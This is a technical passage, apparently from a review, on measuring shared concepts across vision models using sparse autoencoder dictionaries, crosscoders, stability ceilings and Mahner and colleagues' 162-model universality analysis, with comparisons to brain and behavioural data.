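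Cosine similarity can also be misleadingly high. If all activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, so will any two averages of them. For DINOv2, two cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.298, which fell to about 0 after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. A similar effect may inflate similarity scores for NMF, because dictionary entries that spread over few directions will easily have close matches. In Fel and colleagues' results, the dictionaries from both forms of NMF and from the archetypal SAE spread over only about 5 to 7 effective directions, compared with 87 to 142 for the other SAEs.

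Other remedies have been studied less. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct features from several runs and obtained more stable SAEs that explained as much variance. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes a penalty on the SAE's weights. Training one dictionary for several models at once avoids the matching step, but that dictionary is also initialised randomly.

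### Reading a match against the stability ceiling

Since some instability will remain, researchers need to measure it. The stability ceiling is the score a model gets when compared with itself, using features from two separate runs. Together with the null baseline, it puts a match between models on a clearer scale:

rescaled match = (match − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Suppose two models match at 0.45 and the baseline is 0.01. If the ceiling is 0.5, the rescaled match is 0.44/0.49, or 0.90. The second model matches the first almost as well as the first matches itself, so the score is little evidence that their concepts differ. If the ceiling is 0.9, the rescaled match is 0.44/0.89, or 0.49. The extraction is reliable, but the models reach only about half of the possible agreement, so they probably differ, either in their concepts or in how finely they divide them.

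With a ceiling of 0.5, many features don't reappear even in the same model, and the test can't show whether the other model has them. A rescaled match of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean that the models share 90% of their concepts.

Cornet and colleagues report both reference points for a smaller CLIP encoder. Two SAEs trained on it had a wMPPC of 0.585, and shuffling the images reduced this to 0.0125. In the last layer, this encoder scored 0.353 with SigLIP2 and 0.266 with DINOv2. On a scale where the shuffled score is 0 and the ceiling of 0.585 is 1, these scores become 0.59 and 0.44. But the researchers don't state which layers the ceiling comes from. If it covers all layers, the scores to compare with it are 0.487 for SigLIP2 and 0.504 for DINOv2, which rescale to 0.83 and 0.86. The models would then look much more alike, and SigLIP2 would no longer score higher than DINOv2.

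So the ceiling has to come from the same layers, images, dictionary size and matching rule as the comparison between models. Three other conditions matter:

- The ceiling must use the same measure. Most published seed figures are cosine similarities between dictionary directions, which can't serve as a ceiling for correlations between activations.
- The two runs need independent starting points. A shared start raises the ceiling artificially and makes every other model look less similar than it is.
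- Both models need a ceiling, because a feature can go unmatched when the second model's SAE happens to miss it. Predicting the feature from the second model's neurons, as RSVC does, removes this source of error.

Computing a ceiling for each feature also helps. If a CLIP feature correlates at 0.95 with its counterpart in a second CLIP dictionary but at only 0.3 with anything in DINOv2, it may well be specific to CLIP. If it reaches only 0.35 in the second CLIP dictionary, we can learn almost nothing about DINOv2 from the 0.3.

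This ceiling doesn't account for differences between training runs of the vision model itself. Kondapaneni and colleagues' two copies of DINO shared the same pretrained weights and differed only in fine-tuning, so two separately pretrained DINO models might well score below 0.89. They did compare two ResNet-18 classifiers trained with different seeds, and found that their concepts were highly similar.

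## Training one feature dictionary for several models

Matching separate dictionaries is difficult partly because each one depends on chance differences in its training run. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) avoids the matching step by training a single dictionary for several models. An entry has the same number in every model, so entry 40 should respond to the same concept in each. However, the training procedure favours entries the models have in common, which makes it harder to tell how much they really share.

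### How a universal SAE works

A universal SAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, but all the encoders output a code of the same length. The code gives the strength of each dictionary entry on an image patch. The direction for a given entry can differ between models, so entry 40, for example, may have different directions in DINOv2's and SigLIP's activations.

During training, a code computed from any one model has to rebuild the activations of all of them. One training step goes as follows:

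1. Pick one model at random, say SigLIP.
2. Take a batch of images and collect all the models' activations on the same patches.
3. Run SigLIP's activations through SigLIP's encoder and apply the TopK rule to the resulting code.
4. Run this code through every model's decoder, which gives a reconstruction of each model's activations.
5. Add up the errors of all the reconstructions.
6. Adjust SigLIP's encoder and decoder to reduce the total, and leave the others as they are.

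If i is the chosen model, Zᵢ its code, and Aⱼ and Dⱼ the activations and dictionary of model j, the loss is

L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZᵢDⱼ‖.

Suppose entry 40 already responds to dog faces in DINOv2. The total in step 5 includes the error in rebuilding DINOv2's activations, so SigLIP's encoder can lower the total by activating entry 40 on dog faces too. Any agreement between the models has to come from the encoders, because the decoders don't adapt to each other in this way. SigLIP's decoder appears only in SigLIP's own error term, so it learns only from SigLIP's codes, provided the program clears gradients after each step, as is usual.

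Thasarathan and colleagues applied this to the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The dictionary had 6,144 entries, eight times the 768 neurons of the widest layer. They trained it on ImageNet's training images and tested it on the validation images. They dropped the class tokens, which SigLIP lacks, and interpolated DINOv2's patches to the 16-pixel grid of the other two models. They put the three models' activations on a common scale.

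### Rebuilding one model from another's code

If two models share features, a code computed from one model's activations should partly reconstruct the other's on new images. The study measured this with R², the fraction of variance that a reconstruction captures. Scores between different models were positive, meaning the reconstructions were better than simply using the average activation, which scores 0.

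*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) reports results for a universal SAE on the same three kinds of model. R² averaged 0.61 when the code and the activations came from the same model and 0.20 when they came from different models, so one model's code captures about a fifth of the variance in another's activations. Predicting the second model's activations from all of the first model's neurons would show whether the models share little more than that or the code misses much of what they share.

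Sharing a dictionary also costs some accuracy within each model. The cost was small for DINOv2 and larger for the other two. Accuracy fell further when Thasarathan and colleagues tested the dictionary on collections of textures and celebrity faces, but most of it survived:

| Model | Separate SAE | Universal SAE, ImageNet | Universal SAE, textures | Universal SAE, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | about 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
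| SigLIP | about 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| ViT | about 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) reports much worse results from training a universal SAE on DINOv2 and the image and text halves of CLIP. Only 45% of its 8,192 entries ever fired in all three, and CLIP's codes captured almost none of the variance in DINOv2. But DINOv2's own codes captured only 11% of it, compared with 77% in the original study. The SAE seems to have failed to learn DINOv2, so this result is poor evidence that DINOv2 and CLIP share nothing.

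### Firing entropy and co-firing

Thasarathan and colleagues used two measures of how widely the models share an entry. Both start by counting the patches on which it fires, meaning that its activation exceeds a threshold. If pᵢ is model i's share of all the firings and M is the number of models, the firing entropy is

−(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log M.

It is 1 if the entry fires equally often in every model and 0 if it fires in only one. The co-fire proportion for a model is the fraction of its firings that fall on patches where the entry fires in all the other models too. Some invented counts for three models show how the measures differ:

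| Firings in the three models | Patches where all three fire | Firing entropy | Co-fire proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 90, 10 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.01, 0.11, 1.00 |
| 500, 500, 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0, 0, undefined |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 800 | 1.00 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |

The third row has the maximum entropy even though the models never respond to the same patch. Entry 40 might detect dogs in one model, wheels in another and sky in the third, and still score 1 if the three are equally common. High entropy therefore can't establish that the models share a concept, although low entropy shows that an entry favours some of them.

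In the study, more than 1,000 of the 6,144 entries scored 1, the peak, and few scored below 0.2. A second group clustered around 0.6, about the score of an entry that fires equally in two models and never in the third.

The co-fire proportions are better evidence, averaging 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. They were between 0.5 and 0.8 for the roughly 100 entries that contributed most to the reconstructions, which is one reason Thasarathan and colleagues consider universal concepts the important ones. If an entry fired at random on 1% of patches in each model, its co-fire proportion would be only 0.0001. But an entry that fired at random on half of all patches would reach 0.25 by chance, so each entry needs its own baseline from shuffled images.

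For any one entry, the number of patches where all three models fire is the same whichever model one starts from, so DINOv2 can score lower simply because its entries fire on more patches. Its lower figure therefore doesn't show that SigLIP and the ViT have more concepts in common with each other, although Thasarathan and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. To compare pairs of models, one has to count co-firing separately for each pair.

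### Concepts in all three models and in only one

The shared entries ranged from simple to complex. Some responded to yellow or blue, and others to curves, thin wiry objects or the contrast between a bird and the sky. One responded to dogs' faces but not their eyes, one to bolts of either metal or rubber, and one to the open jaws of animals. An entry for animals' lower jaws also responded to human jaws in the celebrity photographs, so it was probably not tied to ImageNet's animal classes.

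Entries that fired almost only in DINOv2 responded to depth, perspective and geometry, such as corners, the top face of a box and the brim of a dome. Label-based methods tend to miss such cues. SigLIP's own entries often responded to both a thing and its written form. One fired for star shapes and the word "star", and another for musical instruments and printed notes. This makes sense for a model trained on captions, although the dictionary never received activations from SigLIP's text encoder.

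The team identified these concepts by looking at images, and the examples don't show how many of the model-specific entries fit the description. Zhu and Luo used a different method and also found geometric and spatial patterns specific to DINOv2 and language-related ones specific to SigLIP, which makes the contrast more credible. But the models were also trained on different images, so the training objective may not be the cause.

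### Making an image for each model

Photographs that activate a dictionary entry contain many things, so they may not reveal which one causes the activation. Activation maximisation instead starts from an artificial image and adjusts it until the activation is as high as possible. A penalty keeps the image from turning into noise.

The coordinated version does this separately in each model for the same dictionary entry, producing one image per model. Differences between the images suggest how the models differ in what they respond to. The method adjusts only the positions of the image's light and dark waves (their phase) and keeps their strengths fixed, which makes the results look more natural.

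DINOv2's images showed simple patterns, such as curves and crosses, at a larger size than the other two models' images did. One entry responded to brown grass in photographs, but some models' images for it contained birds as well as grass. Those models may have learned that birds and grass appear together, in which case the entry doesn't represent quite the same concept in every model. One could test this by showing each model the images made for all three, with and without the birds.

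### Does the loss create the agreement it finds?

The main objection to a universal SAE is that its loss favours entries shared across models. Suppose one entry explains 1% of the variance in all three models and another explains 1% in DINOv2 only. When both are active, the shared entry reduces the summed error about three times as much. Because the number of active entries is limited, a feature found in only one model has to explain roughly three times as much variance there to be included. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this selection pressure.

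But if two models had nothing in common, no code from one could predict the other's activations on images outside the training set, whatever loss the dictionary was trained with. The positive scores on validation images are therefore evidence of sharing. The objection does cast doubt on the proportion of entries that are shared, because the dictionary may have left out many features specific to one model.

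Training with this loss can create a shared entry by combining several features from one model, as regression between separate dictionaries can. For example, it can add up one model's features for dogs' heads, bodies and legs to match another model's single "dog" feature.

As a partial check, the team matched entries in the universal dictionary one-to-one with those in SAEs trained separately on each model. Cosine similarity exceeded 0.5 for 23% of entries in SigLIP, 26% in DINOv2 and 38% in the ViT. Random directions with the same mean and variance produced no matches above 0.5. For the 1,000 entries that co-fired most, the average similarity was 0.65 in DINOv2, 0.52 in the ViT and 0.40 in SigLIP. Many of the most widely shared entries, at least in DINOv2, therefore also appear when an SAE is trained on one model alone.

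Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that the unmatched entries are shared concepts missed by training a separate dictionary for each model. But some of the mismatch must come from random starting weights, and the study gives no stability ceiling to show how much.

### Crosscoders and the neglect of private features

Researchers have looked more closely at the bias towards sharing in crosscoders, another kind of joint dictionary, used mostly to compare language models. A crosscoder sums or averages the outputs of all the encoders before choosing which entries to keep, so all the models have exactly the same code, and firing entropy and co-firing would be perfect by construction.

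To find out which model an entry belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder directions, d_A and d_B:

relative norm = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared entry, and a value near 1 suggests one specific to model A. But a value of 0.5 doesn't mean either model would activate the entry by itself. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found that a crosscoder's separate encoders generally couldn't translate one model's activations into the other's, and didn't even give matching codes.

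Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, measured the bias on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They created two "models" with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Every crosscoder they tried learned these concepts later in training than the shared ones, and smaller dictionaries missed more of them.

Their remedy is to reserve some entries for each model. An entry reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so using it for a shared concept brings no advantage in training. This recovered more of the private concepts but usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts assigned to reserved entries. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes the same problem. The researcher also chooses what share of entries to reserve (5% in one comparison of two language models),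 so that share can't be used to estimate how many private features exist.

Dhimoila and colleagues report a more encouraging result for universal SAEs from another experiment with known shared and private factors. They added a loss for rebuilding one model's activations from the other's code, and the dictionary recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones. The results may differ because each model kept its own code, or because of the dictionary's capacity. A joint loss therefore doesn't always remove private features, and a larger dictionary should reduce the risk of losing them.

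Relative norms can also mislead in the opposite way. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a penalty on the sum of activations can make shared features look specific to one model, which is a reason to use BatchTopK instead. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) argues that crosscoders overestimate sharing when the models differ a lot. Part of its evidence is that many "shared" entries had unrelated directions in the two models, but this is weak evidence because directions in different models aren't directly comparable.

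### Private entries in vision models

By late 2026, a few vision studies had added dictionary entries private to each model. Zhu and Luo use one encoder and one shared dictionary for all the models, plus a private dictionary for each. A trainable gate sets how each entry is split between the shared and private dictionaries. For the ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared dictionary alone had an average R² of 0.54, and adding the private ones raised it to 0.60.

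These scores can't show that most of what the dictionary captures is common to all three models. The method first randomly projects each model's activations into a common space, where vectors from different models are nearly uncorrelated. If all three models produced the same code for a patch, the shared dictionary would give them the same reconstruction. The best single reconstruction of three uncorrelated vectors is their average, which captures only about a third of the variance. A score of 0.54 is higher than that, so the models often use different dictionary entries, or the same entries at different strengths.

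*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) derives a similar limit for image and text features that share a dictionary entry. If their directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, using one direction for both loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the signal, which is half when the directions are at right angles. A universal SAE avoids this loss because each model has its own decoder.

A better test of Zhu and Luo's dictionary is to take an image's shared reconstruction in one model and use it to search for the same image in another. With four models and 5,000 validation images, the right image ranked first about 3% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance. The models share something, but much less than the reconstruction scores suggest. The split also depends on the weight given to each goal in the loss, and Zhu and Luo know of no principled way to set the weight that controls the gate.

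*From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the image encoder of a vision-language model with a ViT, both adapted for driving. The dictionary has 64 shared entries and 16 private ones per model. The ViT's shared entries captured 54% of the variance in the vision-language encoder, compared with 64% for the encoder's own shared entries. The encoder's shared entries captured 62% of the variance in the ViT, compared with 78% for the ViT's own. With so few entries, each one probably mixes many concepts, so these figures measure shared information better than they measure individual features.

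*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and forces 6% of a crosscoder's entries to be shared. It compares models before and after compression, so it provides no evidence about different training objectives.

### Controls for a joint dictionary

To measure how much agreement the loss produces by itself, a researcher can shuffle one model's images before training, so that the dictionary trains on activations from mismatched photographs, and then score the dictionary on new images. In a version of this test by Ang and colleagues, shuffling reduced the similarity between the original representations to near zero and substantially reduced the similarity between the shared codes. Their loss explicitly rewards agreement between the shared codes, so they treat that agreement only as a check that training worked and base their conclusions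 on other measures.

An untrained network with random weights is a stricter control. Its activations still reflect colour, brightness and position, so a joint dictionary should find some entries that the untrained network shares with a trained model. Only entries that the trained models share with each other but not with the untrained network are likely to reflect what they learned. None of the vision studies described here seems to have included an untrained network when training a joint dictionary.

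The untrained-network control matters most for methods that enforce agreement. SPARC adds up the encoders' outputs and makes every model use the same K entries for an image. To test whether an entry represents the same concept in each model, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared the labels of the 50 images that activated it most in each. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80, compared with 0.22 for their universal SAE. It was still 0.73 without the loss for rebuilding one model's activations from another's, so most of the agreement came from the shared-entry rule. That rule would also apply to an untrained network, which might score well too.

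Such controls are needed even when the dictionary's entries are interpretable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, in tests on language models, dictionaries built with part of the training left out scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Held-out models can be used to test whether a dictionary applies beyond the models it was trained on. Zhu and Luo froze their encoder, gate and shared dictionary, then trained a linear adapter and a private dictionary for CLIP. The shared dictionary explained about half the variance in CLIP's activations. Adding the private dictionary raised the total R² to 0.83, higher than for any of the original models, which suggests that the adapter had made CLIP's activations easier to reconstruct. Running an untrained network through the same procedure would show how much of the result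 comes from the adapter. Reporting which dictionary entries fire on the same patches in CLIP as in the original models would also help, because the total R² doesn't identify which concepts are shared.

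## Comparing 162 models by how they group images

Joint dictionaries have so far covered three or four vision models at a time. Mahner and colleagues compared 162 models by looking only at which images each one treats as similar, not at its neurons. They broke each model's similarities into 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappears in the other models.

### From distances to dimensions

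The team recorded each model's penultimate-layer vector z for 22,248 photographs of objects from THINGS. Within one model, the similarity of images i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

The similarity is 1 for two images with the same vector and approaches 0 as the vectors move apart. The constant σ sets how fast it falls. The team chose σ separately for each model, typically at 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance between images. When σ is 0.5 times the median, two images at the median distance have a similarity of 0.14, and two at half that distance have a similarity of 0.61. The similarities therefore mostly reflect which images are close to each other.

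Symmetric non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table S as WWᵀ. W has a row for each image, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension, and its entries, called loadings, give the strength of that dimension in each image. To get the similarity of two images, one multiplies their loadings on each dimension and adds up the results. Here is an invented example with two dimensions:

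| Image | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1 |
| Red parrot | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The parrot has a similarity of 0.7 with both the dog and the fire engine, which have nothing in common. Someone looking at the pictures would probably call the first dimension "animal" and the second "red".

This method avoids having to align the models' axes. S depends only on distances, which stay the same when the neurons are rotated or reordered, so the two fur-and-wheels models would produce the same S and the same dimensions. Dimensions from different models are directly comparable because each is a list of loadings for the same 22,248 images. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) instead aligns the models. It removes the differences in rotation and order by mapping many models into one common space, where researchers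 can see which images the models represent similarly.

Distances alone wouldn't determine the dimensions, because rotating the columns of W leaves WWᵀ unchanged too. Requiring W to have no negative numbers rules out most of those rotations. In the example, the dog and the fire engine have a similarity of 0, so their rows must be at right angles. With two dimensions and no negative numbers, each row must then lie along a different axis, and only the order of the dimensions is undetermined. Real images rarely separate this cleanly, so repeated runs give somewhat different dimensions.

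A dimension found this way describes how a model groups images. It need not correspond to any neuron or direction in the network, so this method can't identify which parts of two networks match.

### The universality score

To compare a dimension w in one model with a dimension v in another, the team used the squared cosine similarity:

match = (w · v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²).

The Hungarian algorithm pairs the two models' 50 dimensions one-to-one. Even unrelated dimensions overlap somewhat, because their values are never negative. To correct for this, the team shuffled the images of one model 1,000 times, repeated the pairing each time and took the 95th percentile of the results as the threshold. It then made the same adjustment that Gröger and colleagues made to similarity scores. A dimension's universality score is its average corrected match with the other 161 models.

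A score of 0.5 can mean a perfect match in half the models or a moderate match in all of them. One-to-one pairing also lowers the score of a dimension that other models split into parts, though this doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. The order of the scores stayed similar when the team instead predicted each dimension by regression from another model's dimensions (a rank correlation of 0.82), and it changed even less when they let several dimensions share a partner (0.98).

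### How much the models share

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54 and averaged about 0.20. Repeated factorisations of the same model gave a median stability ceiling of 0.84. The most widely shared dimension therefore reached 64% of the ceiling, and the average one about 23%, so "universal" here means "more widely shared than most". The team acknowledges that the ceiling is probably too high because it leaves out differences between training runs of the same model.

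The ranking of models by average score was fairly robust. It correlated at 0.81 with the ranking on ObjectNet, at 0.97 with rankings based on random subsets of 32 models, and at 0.83 with a ranking that compared each model only with models of other architecture types. However, it correlated at 0.89 with a ranking by CKA, an ordinary measure of overall similarity, so a model's average score adds little to CKA, and the scores of individual dimensions are more informative.

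The team also ran the controls that the joint dictionaries lacked:

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Each other | 0.223 |

Noise scores slightly above 0 because about 5% of accidental matches pass the threshold, and the others count as 0 instead of as negative numbers. In the last row, untrained networks agree with each other about as much as trained models do, so agreement within a group of networks doesn't show that they learned anything. But the untrained networks' dimensions hardly ever appear in trained models, so most of what the trained models share must come from training.

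To find out what the dimensions represent, the team selected 1,059 of them, ranging from the least to the most shared, and showed people the 64 images with the highest loadings on each, with at most one per kind of object. The raters decided whether the images shared a concept ("semantic"), an appearance ("visual"), both or neither. The majority chose "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions. For the most shared, the majority chose "neither" for 4% and "semantic" or "both" for 80%. Purely visual dimensions were about equally common at every level of sharing.

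The labels are only moderately reliable. When the team split a dimension's raters into two groups, the groups typically chose the same label in 57% of splits. Agreement was highest for "neither" (77%) and lowest for "both" (35%), so the contrast between 78% and 4% is more reliable than the division between semantic and visual. The raters' task was also easier than the test that defines a recognisable feature, because they didn't have to predict which new images would activate a dimension.

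A check without raters supports the semantic reading. The team tried to predict each dimension's loadings using either WordNet, a database of how word meanings are related, or simple image statistics such as colour and edges. Dimensions that WordNet predicted well tended to have high universality scores (a rank correlation of 0.68). The corresponding correlation for image statistics was 0.

Near the output, shared dimensions are mostly about kinds of objects, but this isn't true throughout the network. A tenth of the way through, the average universality score was 0.38, almost twice that of the penultimate layer, but raters called only 3% of the dimensions semantic. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the team compared each model only with others at the same depth. The correlation between universality and semantic content rose steadily with depth, from 0.26 to 0.61.

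### Does the training objective matter?

The team ran five controlled comparisons of the models' average scores, and three of these comparisons concern the training objective. The effect size ω² estimates the share of the variation between models that is explained by how the comparison groups the models, and g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Models | Effect size | Corrected p |
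|---|---|---|---|
| Taskonomy networks, by type of task | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive and other self-supervised ResNet-50s | 10 | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| SimCLR, SLIP and CLIP | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Four types of architecture | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or 21,000 classes | 12 | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

Among the Taskonomy networks, which share an architecture and training images, the type of task had a clear effect. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes averaged about 0.12, followed by those trained on 3D tasks and then those trained on geometric tasks. Networks trained on 2D tasks such as removing noise averaged about 0.05, hardly more than untrained networks. Even the best group was far below the median of 0.22 for all models.

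Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrow training tasks. The training images, which all show the insides of buildings, could also be responsible. In a separate comparison of four AlexNets with the same self-supervised objective, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056 and the one trained on ImageNet scored 0.106.

The mix of models could explain part of the difference between tasks. At least 64 of the 162 models, or 40%, learned to classify ImageNet photographs. A dimension from one of these models that matched perfectly in the other 63 and in no other model would score 63/161, or 0.39, which is twice the average. A dimension from one of the 25 Taskonomy networks that matched only in the other 24 could score at most 24/161, or 0.15. The score therefore favours whatever object classifiers have in common, so it isn't surprising that object classification came out as the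 most universal Taskonomy task. Random subsets of the collection keep roughly the same mix, so comparing them can't reveal this bias. Averaging the matches within each type of objective first, and then across types, would remove most of it.

The other two comparisons of objectives were not statistically significant, but they were too small to show that the objective doesn't matter. The team multiplied each p-value by five because it had planned five comparisons. Without this correction, the p-values would be about 0.013 for contrastive training and 0.086 for the SLIP family. The correction is sensible because it reduces false positives, but it also makes real effects harder to detect.

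For the nine SLIP-family models, ω² (the estimated share of variation explained by the objective) had to reach about 0.69 to be significant. If the true share were 38%, as the study estimates, a test this small would detect it only about 12% of the time. The CLIP models scored lower than the SimCLR and SLIP models, but nine models are too few to tell whether captions caused the difference. The sample of ten ResNet-50s is also too small. Contrastive models in that group scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than the others, a very large gap, but significance required about 1.9.

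The result for architecture is better evidence of a small effect, since it comes from 64 models and its 95% confidence interval for ω² runs from −0.02 to 0.29. The estimated effects of the training objective are larger than that of architecture, but most of the tests of the objective are weaker. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* also found that the objective mattered more than architecture or size, though for a different measure.

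Mahner and colleagues conclude that "no single inductive bias accounts for universality", where an inductive bias is a design choice such as the architecture, objective or training data. They add that the objective "may slightly modulate" universality in some groups of models. The first statement is reasonable if it means that shared dimensions don't depend on one way of training. Eighty percent of models had at least one dimension in the most shared quarter and at least one in the least shared quarter. But "slightly" is hard to reconcile with an ω² of 0.60 in the set with the tightest controls.

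Two of the study's other results also suggest that the objective matters:

- The team compared nine models before and after extra training that made their similarities more like people's. The average universality score rose from 0.203 to 0.258, and it rose in eight of the nine models. This is the study's most direct test of changing the objective, because each model serves as its own control.
- Seven CLIP models trained on different web collections had more similar scores than seven models drawn at random (p = 0.009). The team takes this as a sign that the choice of training data matters little. But the seven also share an objective and an architecture, so their scores would be similar if either of those largely determined universality.

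A model's average score also doesn't show whether its dimensions match those of models with a different objective. CLIP and SimCLR models could have equal averages even if the dimensions in each group matched each other well but matched the other group's badly. Comparing matches within objectives with matches between them would answer this, and it would need no new recordings because the team has published the dimensions of all 162 models. However, those models include no masked autoencoders, GANs or diffusion models, so the study provides little evidence about models that learn by reconstructing or generating images.

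### Object photographs and broad dimensions

THINGS, like other object-centred datasets, favours dimensions for kinds of objects over dimensions for layout or perspective. In the most shared tenth of dimensions, 78% of the variation in loadings was between kinds of objects, compared with 29% in the least shared tenth and about 8% expected by chance. The models might agree just as well about properties that vary between photographs of the same kind of object. The team tried to test this by scoring universality within each kind, but 12 images per kind were too few, and the real scores looked the same as shuffled ones.

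The second limit is that the analysis uses only 50 dimensions, whereas the universal SAE of Thasarathan and colleagues had 6,144 entries. If 50 dimensions divided up the 1,854 kinds of objects in THINGS evenly, each would cover about 37 kinds. That leaves room for "animal" or "vehicle" but hardly for "dog face" or "curve", and whole-image vectors make small features even harder to find. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis with 10 to 200 dimensions, and the ranking of models changed little up to 100, but a stable ranking doesn't show whether models share finer features. The team also notes that adding up non-negative dimensions can't recover features stored in superposition.

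A model-specific dimension may therefore be a poor summary of several finer features, some of which other models also have. That would fit the raters' finding that most such dimensions look like a random mixture of images. The 78% share of uninterpretable dimensions comes from this decomposition, and a finer decomposition of the same models could give a very different figure.

### Predicting principal components across networks

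An earlier study, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, avoids some of these limits. Chen and Bonner used everyday scenes from COCO, layers throughout each network and more than 200,000 dimensions. Their dimensions are the principal components of each layer's activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

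They predicted each component from another network's activations, using a regression that could draw on all the sampled layers. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out images, and a component's universality is its median score across the other networks. Like other regression scores, this is more lenient than one-to-one matching.

The study covered three sets of trained networks: 20 ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, and 9 ResNet-50s trained with different objectives. In every set, most components scored near 0 and a small group scored close to 1.

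The networks in the first set share an objective, architecture and training data, which gives a comparison that the 162-model study lacks. Even so, most of each network's components couldn't be predicted from the other networks, so a component that is missing under a different objective may be missing for some other reason. Chen and Bonner did not expect the pattern for different objectives to look much the same, but it did. Because the sets also differ in network size and training images, subtracting one result from another would not isolate the effect of the objective.

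The number of components near 0 may also be too high. The regressions involved thousands of candidate neurons but only 872 images, about 700 of them for fitting, so a regression could easily miss a weak component even if the other network contained it.

The link between sharing and meaning also appears in the nine ResNet-50s, which were tested on images of scenes that weren't balanced across 1,854 kinds of objects. Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal components from the networks' penultimate layers and found that they grouped the scenes by content, such as people, sports, animals and food. Similarities between images on these components correlated at 0.37 with similarities between the images' captions. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal components and 0.05 for the most universal components of untrained networks. However, all nine networks had learned from ImageNet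 photographs, and the two studies aren't fully independent, since Bonner is an author of both.

### Evidence from brains and behaviour

If the shared dimensions reflect the visual world and not the habits of engineers, they should also appear in animals and people. Both studies tested this. Chen and Bonner used brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 scenes, and measured how well each person's brain activity predicted each component. They then correlated this "brain similarity" with universality:

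| Set of networks | Correlation | After controlling for the component's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different architectures | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Different objectives | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Controlling for rank matters because the first few components, which vary most, are easier to predict from anything. It removes about half of the correlation in the set with different objectives. The correlation is highest for the untrained networks, so a high correlation can't by itself show that training produced the link. The better evidence is that the shared components of trained networks were much more similar to the brain than those of untrained networks.

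Mahner and colleagues compared their 162 models with recordings from two monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The monkeys had seen the same 22,248 photographs. Models with higher average universality predicted the activity better, with a correlation of 0.74 across models. They also used about 4.6 million human judgments, in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Models with higher universality made the same choice as people more often, with a correlation of 0.76.

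Object categories could explain these correlations, since monkeys, people and models may all separate animals from tools. After the team controlled for how closely each model's dimensions followed object categories, the correlation with the monkey recordings stayed at 0.76, and the correlation with human judgments fell to 0.58. This control uses only a single average per model, so it doesn't remove the categories from the comparison. The 162 models also aren't independent. The 25 Taskonomy networks all have low universality, and if they also predict brains and behaviour badly, the gap between them and the other models could account for much of both correlations.

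Untrained networks that shared more dimensions with other untrained networks predicted human judgments better (a correlation of 0.67), although untrained networks did only slightly better than guessing. There was no such link for the monkey recordings (0.06). Architecture and the statistics of images may therefore explain part of the agreement with human judgments, while the agreement with the monkey recordings seems to depend on training.

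Good predictions can also mislead when the method of comparison is flexible. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments to test whether predictive accuracy identifies the model that matches people. They warn that the best-fitting model may be the wrong one. This concern applies more to the monkey recordings, which the team predicted by regression, than to the odd-one-out judgments, for which the team used the models' similarities without fitting.

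Some researchers draw a stronger conclusion, known as the universal representation hypothesis, which was debated at CCN (2025), a neuroscience conference. It holds that what networks share with humans is exactly what they share with each other. If so, there would be little point in comparing models to find the most brain-like one.

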